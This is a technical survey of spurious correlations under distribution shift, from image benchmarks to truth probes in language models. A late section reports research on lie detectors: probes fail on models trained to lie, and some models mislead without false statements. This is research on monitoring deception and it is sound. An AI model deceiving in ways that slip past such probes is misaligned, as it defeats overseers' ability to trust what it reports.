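Waterbirds is a synthetic dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds that Sagawa and colleagues used to study model size. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues describe the correlation between bird and background as reversed in the test data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) instead classes Waterbirds as a subpopulation shift, where the concern is that the proxy is wrong for a minority group of examples.

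The difference matters little for the usual score, which is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When a waterbird appears on land or a landbird on water, the background indicates the wrong bird. Accuracy on these pictures therefore estimates accuracy under a fully reversed correlation, however many the test set contains.

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) makes the reversal explicit, using about 152,000 AI-generated pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. In the one-to-one versions, each breed usually appears on its own background in training and on a different one in the test. In the many-to-many versions, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds in training and the other two share another pair. The test swaps the pairs, which the researchers compare to two groups of animals migrating into each other's habitats.

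After standard training, the accuracy of two image networks in the test was as follows:

| Version | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 72.2% | 77.5% |
| One-to-one, medium | 69.9% | 76.6% |
| One-to-one, hard | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 47.0% | 58.7% |

Accuracy on new pictures with the training backgrounds was 98–99%, so the reversal lowered accuracy by between about 15 and 52 percentage points. Every score is still well above the 25% expected from guessing. In the many-to-many versions, a network would get every test picture wrong if it used the background to choose the pair of breeds and the dog's appearance only to choose between those two, so the networks must have used the dog's appearance for more than that.

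How far performance drops also depends on the particular pictures. All three many-to-many versions have the same structure, with a perfect correlation that fully reverses, but the ResNet50 lost about 30 points more on the medium version than on the easy one. The researchers ranked the versions by how a standard classifier performed and gave no theoretical reason for the differences.

### Word overlap, language and time

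In natural language inference, a model must classify whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, sentences that share most of their words often follow from each other, so word overlap is a useful proxy. The test set HANS includes pairs such as "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse", which contain the same words but differ in meaning. Overlap is high throughout HANS, so it doesn't help predict the answer, and a model that relies on it is wrong whenever the second sentence does not follow.

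Teney and colleagues cite McCoy and colleagues (2019), who trained copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds. The copies had similar accuracy on ordinary inference data, but their accuracy on HANS varied widely. Similarly, predictors in the running example can have very different reliance shares but the same source R².

*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a larger language model that also followed a planted proxy. The experimenters fine-tuned the model to distinguish code from prose, using data in which all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English. When they swapped the languages, the model classified passages by language. Both rules fit every training example, so the experiment tests which feature the model learns more easily, not whether it can learn from exceptions.

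Teney and colleagues also found a harmful shift that occurred naturally in the data. They fine-tuned a small version of BERT to sort abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 categories, with training and test abstracts from different periods. Across training runs and methods, higher accuracy in the training period tended to go with lower accuracy in the test period. Something that helped in one period evidently hurt in the other, but the experiment does not show what it was.

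Most of these results come from networks that are small and old by current standards, such as ResNet50 and BERT. They show that the problem can occur, but the exact accuracies are not estimates for the large models of 2025 and 2026.

### When source and target accuracy rise together

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong positive relation between models' source and target accuracy in tests on everyday objects, satellite images and wildlife. If harmful proxies were common, one might expect models that are better in the source domain to be worse in the target domain fairly often. The positive relation held across network designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals.

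Such comparisons usually plot accuracy on the probit scale, which converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. On this scale the models lie close to a straight line, which is why the pattern is called "accuracy on the line".

Models can rely on reversed proxies and still produce a rising line. In the running example, suppose that several predictors all have a reliance share of 0.25 but contain different amounts of extra noise, with variance n. Their R² is 0.8 − n/5 on the source data and 0.6 − n/5 after a full reversal. Every predictor loses 0.2, yet a plot of one score against the other is a perfect rising line. The line shows only that the predictors differ more in general quality than in how much they rely on proxies.

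### Inverse relations

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse relations because their models were too similar. Different network designs can share biases, such as a bias toward simple features, so testing many designs does not guarantee varied models. Keeping only the models with the best source accuracy also discards the ones that could reveal a trade-off.

To get more variety, they took ten networks that other researchers had trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer. Varying the random seed and the number of passes through the data gave 1,000 ordinary ERM models. They also trained 24,000 models with a penalty that pushes the models in each batch to respond to different features.

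As training went on, the ordinary models for nearly all of the ten networks had slightly higher source accuracy and lower target accuracy. The more varied models showed this trade-off clearly. Their source and target accuracy rose together up to a point, after which target accuracy fell as source accuracy kept rising. When the researchers plotted all ten networks together using only the ordinary models from the last training pass, the points formed a vertical line, which hid the trade-off.

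The penalty produces models that few people would train in practice, and the researchers set its strength to get a wide range of source accuracies. But the ordinary models followed the same pattern over a narrower range, so the penalty did not create it. The researchers then tested five more datasets with common training methods and found inverse relations in four, including Waterbirds and the preprint abstracts. They say the frequency of such cases is hard to estimate, and datasets chosen for studying domain shift are not a random sample of real uses.

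They criticise Lynch and colleagues for reporting no correlation between source and target accuracy on Spawrious. All the models in that comparison had been tuned for source accuracy and scored 98–99%, so source accuracy varied too little to show a correlation.

An inverse relation between source and target performance is also limited evidence of a reversal, because it can occur without one. In the running example with drivers measured with an error variance of 0.1, adding 100 proxies raises the source R² from 0.780 to 0.798. If the proxies' signal vanishes in the target domain, the R² of the predictor with proxies drops to about 0.14 there, while that of the predictor without them stays at 0.780. Adding the proxies therefore improves source performance but harms target performance, even though no correlation has changed sign.

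### Memorised label noise

Wrong labels can turn a positive relation into a negative one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks to classify satellite images into 30 categories. The training data had a planted correlation between region and label, as well as label noise with a probability of 0.5. The test images came from the original dataset, without the planted correlation.

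| Training data | Did the networks fit every training label? | Relation between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With label noise | yes | negative |
| With label noise | no | positive, but weaker |
| Without label noise | yes | positive |

A model that fits every label in noisy data memorises the wrong ones. The planted correlation alone did not make the relation negative, and further experiments suggest that label noise alone did not either. In a version of Colored MNIST, the relation was similarly positive at low levels of noise and negative at high levels. The colour correlation was smaller in the test data than in the training data, so here too the proxy weakened but did not reverse.

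The researchers' theorem explains how this can happen in a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and predicts the positive class if the total, the score, is above zero. Some inputs are signal and determine the true label perfectly. The rest are nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The domain shift adds a random amount to each nuisance feature and leaves the signal alone. The theorem has three conditions:

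- **Sensitivity.** Every nuisance feature that the classifier uses has a weight between τ and M.
- **Misalignment.** On average, the shift moves the nuisance features against their weights. The weighted average of these movements is at least γ in the harmful direction.
- **Small margin.** For every example that the classifier labels positive, the score is no higher than kτγ, where k is the number of nuisance features in use.

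The last two conditions fit together. If each of k features has a weight of at least τ and the average push is at least γ, the shift lowers the score by at least kτγ on average, which is enough to bring any of these scores down to zero or below. The theorem turns this into a probability. With C for the highest score and σ for a bound on the spread of each random movement, the chance that a positive example changes sides is at least

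1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

In a hypothetical example, all nuisance weights are 0.1, the average push is 0.5, σ is 1 and no score exceeds 2. With 50 nuisance features, the guaranteed minimum error rate on these examples is 22%. With 100, it is 99%, because the total push grows faster than its random variation.

Memorising label noise makes the first condition likely to hold. The classifier cannot fit a wrong label using the signal, so it has to use nuisance features. A larger dataset contains more wrong labels, so the classifier needs more nuisance features to fit them. In a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% label noise, adding data raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy, whereas without label noise it raised both.

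The misalignment condition is the hardest to justify. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a shift is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the weights and that a slight misalignment is enough. But a slight misalignment makes γ small, so the margin condition applies only to very low scores. In their simulations, the relation was negative when the angle between the shift and the most harmful direction was below 45 degrees, and it became more positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. With 299 nuisance features, a shift in a random direction would almost always be within 10 degrees of a right angle.

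The shift therefore has to run against the predictor's weights, as it does when a proxy reverses. In the running example, the reversal lowers every proxy by 2G for a patient with a high value of G, and the predictor gives every proxy a positive weight. Losing a planted correlation has a similar but smaller effect, which may be why the satellite experiment needed a planted correlation.

### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

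Wenzel and colleagues (2022) found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness in a large comparison and advised practitioners to focus on source accuracy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues against relying on such comparisons, because most benchmarks do not test for harmful proxies.

The paper's argument rests on conditions under which a distribution shift reveals reliance on spurious features. When these conditions hold, there is no "accuracy on the line", meaning a strong positive correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. A benchmark that shows this correlation therefore does not meet the conditions, and good results on it are not evidence that a model would stay accurate under a harmful shift. The paper's audit of leading datasets found the correlation in most of them. According to Stanford HAI, the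 paper recommends prioritizing benchmarks without it and warns against averaging results across datasets.

The inference works in only one direction, because a benchmark can lack a rising line for other reasons, such as severe shifts that defeat every model or memorised label noise. The argument also does not establish how common harmful shifts are outside benchmarks. If most shifts in practice are mild, a benchmark with a rising line may represent ordinary use well, though it cannot show what happens in exceptional cases. Those cases may matter more than the average to a hospital that must avoid rare but serious failures. The paper suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build better tests.

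Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such failures inside existing benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, then searched for a set of target examples that would minimize the correlation between the models' source accuracy and their accuracy on that set. The table shows the largest sets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Target examples | Largest selection | Share |
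|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in four photo collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Camera-trap animals | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in photographs and drawings | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 across all the chest X-rays but −0.60 on the selected 55,000. The better models' gains must therefore have come from the other 16,433 images, and those gains were large enough to outweigh losses on the selected majority.

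A search for negative correlations will find some by chance, so the researchers measured the final correlations on models that the search had not used. The correlations were still negative, though weaker, when those models came from different architecture families. Random selections of the same number of examples kept the positive correlation. These checks show that the pattern extends to new models, but both steps used the same examples, so they do not show that one could predict which new patients would fall in the harmful group.

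Labelling errors might account for some of the pattern. If an image has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be counted as wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, which is evidence against general difficulty or uniform label noise as the cause. But this check covers images that nearly all models get wrong, not those where mainly the better models' predictions differ from the label.

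From the camera-trap pictures, the procedure tended to select infrared images and partly hidden bobcats, and to leave out bobcats in the centre of daylight pictures. The selected X-rays included more patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs. Neither pattern identifies a proxy whose correlation reversed, and the researchers acknowledge that people may be unable to see many of the features involved.

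They also tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them on these tasks. On the selected examples, the correlation with source accuracy was positive for all five datasets they list, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness. The models had not trained specifically on the source data, so both sets of examples may have been equally new to them, or the models may have seen both during training, since many of the datasets are public. In either case, the comparison is no longer between a source and a target domain.

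## Truth probes in language models that reverse on negated statements

A language model converts each word or word fragment of its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and recomputes the list in every layer. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers train these probes on statements labelled true or false, hoping to detect when a model writes something that it internally represents as false.

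The probe reduces thousands of numbers to one and, like other compressed summaries, can keep a proxy for truth. Negated statements can expose such a proxy. A probe trained only on sentences like "Paris is in France" may label true sentences as false and false ones as true when they are negated, as in "Paris is not in France."

### Two features that agree on affirmative statements

Let T be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the polarity P be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that the activations contain two features:

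F₁ = gT + noise of variance 1

F₂ = hTP + noise of variance 1

F₁ encodes truth (T). F₂ encodes truth times polarity (TP), which is whether the sentence would be true without any "not". "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so T and P are both −1 and TP is +1.

In affirmative statements P is always 1, so both features track truth, and no amount of affirmative data can distinguish them. One common kind of probe sets its weights to the average activations of the true statements minus those of the false ones. When trained on affirmative statements, it weights F₁ in proportion to g and F₂ in proportion to h. Its average score is then proportional to (g² + h²)T on affirmative statements and to (g² − h²)T on negated ones. The reliance share α is h²/(g² + h²), and as in the running example, the prediction changes sign once α exceeds ½.

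The accuracies below are calculated from invented values of g and h. The last column is for a probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.

| g | h | α | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Both kinds, after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 97.7% |
| 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.5 | 98.7% | 50.0% | 94.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 98.7% | 9.0% | 84.1% |

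### Accuracy below chance

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found such failures in LLaMA 30b. They used small neural networks as probes rather than linear classifiers. They trained the probes on affirmative statements about several topics, then tested them on a held-out topic and on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give roughly 50% accuracy. In a second round, they added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements from the other test topic.

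| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, second round | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

Five of the six first-round results on negations are below chance, and the sixth is weak. Even the lowest, 37.3%, is far from a complete reversal.

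Levinstein and Herrmann were surprised that the second round helped so little. One reason may be that the training data still contained few negations. For the test on facts, it had 550, about 3% of the total. In the two-feature example with g = 1 and h = 2, a least-squares probe keeps reversing until about 14% of the training statements are negated, and the difference-of-averages probe until 37.5%. Levinstein and Herrmann also expected more negations to give better probes.

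They also tested contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels and trains a probe to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, which is near chance rather than reversed, because the probes had usually learned to detect the negation itself. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, whether or not they were true.

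### What the second feature might be

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest that F₂ could be something like "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. They built sets of simple statements from fixed templates and studied three sizes of LLaMA-2. For statements that place a city in a country, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the largest model assigned to the text, but for the negated versions the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country the model rates most probable is France, which makes the sentence false.

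Truth is easy to confuse with probability. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to detect probability, using non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. When used to classify statements as true or false, these probes were accurate on some sets of statements but worse than chance on others, especially where true statements tend to be improbable.

Probes can reverse even on statements without the word "not". Marks and Tegmark also used statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives the published accuracies of probes trained on the first form and tested on the second as 7% for LLaMA-2-13B and 55% for LLaMA-2-70B. The smaller model's probe reversed almost completely, while the larger model's fell to about chance. A classifier given only the wording, without activations, scored 0%, as would a rule that compares the two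 numbers and ignores the word between them. A probe can therefore reverse because of surface features of the text, without revealing anything about how the model represents truth.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) separated the two features in *Truth is Universal*. In Llama and Gemma models, they found a two-dimensional subspace of the activations that contains a general truth direction and a polarity-sensitive one. The directions that best separate true from false statements mix these two in different proportions for affirmative and negated statements. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports a similar structure in Llama-2, with three perpendicular directions for truth, for the truth of the statement without its negation (corresponding to F₂), and for polarity.

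Bürger and colleagues then built a detector that relies on the general direction, trained it on simple statements, and tested it on lies that a model told in 52 more realistic scenarios. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. Neither of the other two methods reversed in that comparison. The conference abstract gives 82% for the detector on real-world lies, so the result seems to have changed between versions.

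### Layers and model size

The share of each feature in a probe depends on the probe's layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. The probes in the middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

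Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two directions explains. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one. If the two directions behave like F₂ and F₁, α falls from roughly 0.8 at layer 7 to 0.5 at layer 12.

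Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally the same. The two-feature example also produces this pattern, because the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 − 2α. The cosine is −1 if only F₂ is present, 0 if the features are equally strong, and 1 if only F₁ is present.

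Truth probes tend to transfer better to negated statements in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5, a low threshold. Probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics each for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency lies in the model, not the probing technique.

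That can't be the whole explanation, since Poulis and colleagues found that probing a later layer of the same model turned a failing result into a successful one. Depth isn't the whole explanation either, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last few layers of LLaMA 30b and most of their probes still scored below chance on negations. They also used an older model and a different kind of probe, so comparing the two studies can't show which difference mattered.

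### Lies, instructions and harder questions

Recent probes often transfer well to new topics and simple changes of wording, but much less reliably to new kinds of lies and harder tasks. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but its AUROC was only about 0.55 on two further sets. One contained sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's stated opinion. In the other, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counts as a lie because it violates that request.

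A probe trained on this second set had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, largely because the set's labels mark true statements as lies. It is more surprising that probes trained on ordinary truth scored close to 0.5 on the inverted set, since a probe that tracked factual truth regardless of the prompt should score near 0. The request to be dishonest apparently disrupted the signal the probes relied on.

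*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a reversal that the labels do not explain in this way. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an AUROC between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a test of whether models recognise made-up content. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the activations contained the information. On three other datasets, the transferred probes scored between 0.39 and 0.66, which for many models is little better than guessing.

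The original and retrained directions in that experiment were almost perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of 0.08, yet the score was 0.18 rather than near chance. The likely reason, according to Ying and colleagues, is that activations vary far more along some directions than others, so a small overlap along a high-variance direction can dominate the predictions. When they weighted the cosine by the variance of the test data, it predicted transfer between datasets almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine did much worse (R² = 0.56).

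Added instructions and harder tasks can also weaken a probe. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before statements of simple facts made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. Probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy in some layers when it was added. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82 on them, so missing information does not fully explain the first probe's low score.

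High transfer scores need checking too. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer of a lie probe between geography, science and history in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But it used only 12 facts per subject, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the answers' shared surface structure.

The most demanding tests use models trained to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving compared four lie detectors, two of them activation probes. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie. The researchers then trained 13 models to give false answers, and checked in the written reasoning that each model represented the opposite of what it stated. Both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these models. The fourth detector, which read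 the written reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably mislead people without stating anything false.

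### Training on both affirmative and negated statements

In the two-feature example, F₂ has no correlation with truth when the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, so the probe gives it no weight. This prevents the reversal, but it lowers accuracy on affirmative statements when F₂ is the stronger feature, from 98.7% to 84.1% in the last row of the first table. A classifier that also detected the "not" could flip the sign of F₂ on negated statements and use both features, but a linear probe cannot do this because it requires multiplying two features.

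Marks and Tegmark tested the remedy on real activations. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes got better at negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. Training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements also helped, even though most of the test datasets had a very different structure.

A more accurate probe has not necessarily found the direction the model uses. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B to make it treat false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as it does true statements. With difference-of-averages probes, adding negated statements about cities to the training data raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to training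 data made up of "larger than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, although it made the probes more accurate on the same test statements. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

Mixed training also removes only the features that the mixture exposes. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether the general truth direction might combine several features, for example one that reverses on French text. The researchers replied that they could not rule this out, although the direction had held up on new topics, new statement types and realistic lies.

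Varying several attributes at once does not always rule out spurious proxies for truth. Suppose a training set contains affirmative English statements and negated French ones. A feature that codes truth times polarity times language, with +1 for affirmative and for English and −1 for negated and for French, matches truth in every training sentence but reverses on negated English ones. Ruling out every such product requires all combinations of the attributes, which means 4 for two yes-or-no attributes and 1,024 for ten.

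Some attributes are hard to vary in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence, which tend to be easy to verify and widely accepted. A probe could therefore learn "true and commonly believed" instead of "true". Separating the two would require true statements that few people believe but that the model represents as true, and labelling those correctly is much harder than inserting a "not".

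## Tests for reliance on an unstable proxy

Researchers exposed the weakness of truth probes by testing them on negated sentences. They could do this because they already suspected that negation would cause errors and knew the correct labels. People who use a predictor often have no specific cause of failure in mind and no labels from the target domain, so what they can learn depends on the data they have.

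### Two worlds with the same source data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that source data alone cannot reveal which features are safe. Their example has the proportions of Colored MNIST. In the pooled training data, shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases and colour in 85%, and the two make their errors independently. At least two processes can produce these data:

- Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one source domain and 90% in the other, and may reverse in the target domain.
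- Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in every domain. Shape agrees 80% of the time in one source domain and 70% in the other, and may reverse in the target domain.

If nobody recorded which domain each example came from, the data are identical in both worlds. For example, shape, colour and label all match in 63.75% of cases in both. A training algorithm therefore learns the same predictor in both worlds, and a predictor that uses shape or colour can fail in at least one. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any such data, a different process with different stable features could have produced the same distribution.

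They also built image datasets for both worlds. In the test images, the unstable feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Invariance training with inferred domains | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariance training with the true domains | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The software infers domains by splitting the data according to an ordinary model's predictions. This assumes that the model relies on the unstable feature. The ordinary model relies on colour in both worlds, but colour is unstable in only one of them, so the assumption fails in the other.

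Chen, Xiong and colleagues point out in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* that inferred domains can also hide a proxy. Suppose two proxies predict the label, one better than the other, and their errors are independent. An ordinary model follows the better proxy, and the split into inferred domains separates the examples where that proxy is right from those where it is wrong. The weaker proxy is right equally often in both groups, so it looks stable.

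### Measuring reliance on a suspected proxy

Source data can still show how much a predictor relies on a feature that is already suspect. A simple first step is to train a second predictor on that feature alone. Chen and colleagues mention that models given only part of the input score well on standard tests of natural language inference, so those tests contain usable proxies.

A proxy can score well on its own even if the full predictor does not use it. In the running example, 100 proxies without the drivers give a source R² of 0.798, but least squares with unlimited data gives them no weight once the drivers are available. Real models also leave some proxies unused. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found a wording pattern that made one label's odds ten times as high in the training data, but neither of the two language models they tested relied on it. *Uncovering shortcut learning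 in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) compares models trained with and without an accompanying sound, such as wind behind birdsong. Four of the five sound pairs produced a shortcut, but the pairing of dogs with clocks did not.

Testing a model on examples where the proxy gives the wrong label is more informative. In Colored MNIST, a rule that follows colour gets all such training images wrong, while a rule that follows shape gets 75% of them right. The test cannot be run if the data contain no such examples, and it can mislead if those examples are hard for some other reason.

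To rule out other explanations, one can change the suspected feature and see whether the prediction changes. Veitch and colleagues call this a stress test. Ravuru and Srivastava automated it for text by having one language model rewrite each passage to remove a suspicious pattern without changing the correct label, and another check the result. In a sample of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept their label. Removing the pattern lowered the predicted probability of the associated label for 9 of 10 patterns in the language model BERT, and for 6 of 10 in the related model RoBERTa. As a control, they tested 13 patterns of sentiment words in film reviews, which correlate with the label because they express the sentiment it measures. None counted as a shortcut. A rewrite always changes other things too, so the measured effects are upper limits.

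For numerical data, shuffling does a similar job. Suppose an analyst gives each patient in the running example another patient's complete set of proxies. The prediction becomes (1 − α)G + αG′, where G′ is the other patient's signal. Ignoring the noise left in the average proxy, a calculation on the model gives

R² after shuffling = ρ(1 − 2α²)

A full reversal gives ρ(1 − 4α²), so it lowers R² by exactly twice as much as shuffling does. If shuffling lowers R² from 0.80 to 0.70, then α is 0.25, and a reversal would lower R² to 0.60. Without target data, the analyst can work out how much a reversal would lower R², but not whether one will happen.

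A test that shuffles proxies has to shuffle them all together. If a predictor relies entirely on 100 proxies, shuffling one of them lowers R² by less than 0.001, so an analyst who checked them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

### Why the right test depends on causal direction

Often nobody can produce a realistic edited version of an input. A horror film's review cannot easily become the review that the same person would have written of a romantic comedy. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, here the genre, and let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been z. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if

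f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Nobody observes both versions, but the definition implies patterns that one can look for in ordinary data that includes Z. The pattern depends on whether the outcome causes the inputs or vice versa.

In film reviews, the reviewer's rating shapes the words. Suppose that 80% of romantic comedies and 40% of horror films get a good rating. A perfect predictor that uses only the words of praise and blame will predict good ratings at those same rates, so its predictions will correlate with genre even though it does not use genre. The right test compares films with the same rating. Among these films, the predictions should not depend on genre.

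With "helpful" votes on product reviews, the text influences the votes. As before, book buyers are more upbeat than clothes buyers, both in their reviews and in their voting. A predictor that depends only on the quality of the explanation should give cheerful and gloomy reviews the same overall distribution of scores. Comparing reviews with equal votes would be a mistake here. A gloomy clothes review had less generous voters, so it probably needed a better explanation to get as many votes as a cheerful book review. The predictor would therefore score it higher and appear biased towards gloomy reviews. If the association instead comes from how the sample was selected, and is wholly spurious, the right comparison is again among reviews with the same outcome.

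Passing the right test is necessary for counterfactual invariance but doesn't prove it. A predictor could respond to Z by raising some scores and lowering others while the overall distribution stays the same. Neither comparison suits the running example, in which the drivers affect the proxies. If a predictor uses only the drivers, its predictions correlate at 0.89 with every proxy, but shuffling the proxies would correctly show that it uses none of them.

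### Searching for proxies that nobody suspects

These tests all start with a suspected proxy. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined whether three types of explanation method could identify one, including methods that score how much each part of an input influenced a prediction. The researchers trained models that verifiably relied on planted signals. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The influence scores also sometimes pointed to planted signals that the model did not use.

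Newer methods search a model's errors for groups with something in common. The usual score, Precision@10, is the share of a discovered group's ten best-fitting images that belong to a known problem group, such as waterbirds on land. The table combines results from *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) and *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In NICO++, the researchers made object types correlate with their surroundings.

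| Search method | Waterbirds, in *CB-SLICE* | Waterbirds, in *GH-ESD* | NICO++, in *GH-ESD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | 0.05–0.11 | – | – |
| Domino | 0.53–0.72 | 1.00 | 0.24–0.27 |
| FACTS | – | 1.00 | 0.56–0.62 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78–0.83 | – | – |
| GH-ESD | – | 1.00 | 0.64–0.69 |

Domino found the Waterbirds groups perfectly in one comparison and much less reliably in the other. Konforti and colleagues drew their audit images from the training set, which contains few exceptions to the training correlation, and this may explain the lower scores. Auditors of real models usually have data of this kind, so the lower scores are probably the better guide. CB-SLICE also had the advantage of training data with background labels.

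GH-ESD asks a language model to propose conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. It keeps a condition if errors become more common as the condition fits better. On a benchmark of object-detection errors, 74% of its 102 proposals matched a known group of errors, and together they covered 90% of the known groups. A method based on combinations of tags produced 3,666 proposals, of which 36% matched a known group, and together they covered 71% of the groups. The benchmark excludes all errors outside the known groups, so an ordinary dataset would probably produce more false leads. A group of errors also does not always involve a proxy. For example, a detector may miss a partly hidden bicycle just because it is hard to see.

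*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth et al., 2026) splits a network's activations into recurring visual parts and calculates which parts would have to appear or disappear to correct each error. A part is suspicious if adding it would fix missed examples of a class and removing it would fix false alarms. On Waterbirds, the suspicious parts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, compared with 0.15 for the others, counting only statistically significant correlations. On CelebA, where the known proxy for blond hair is gender, the figures were 0.16 and 0.12, a difference too small to be of much use.

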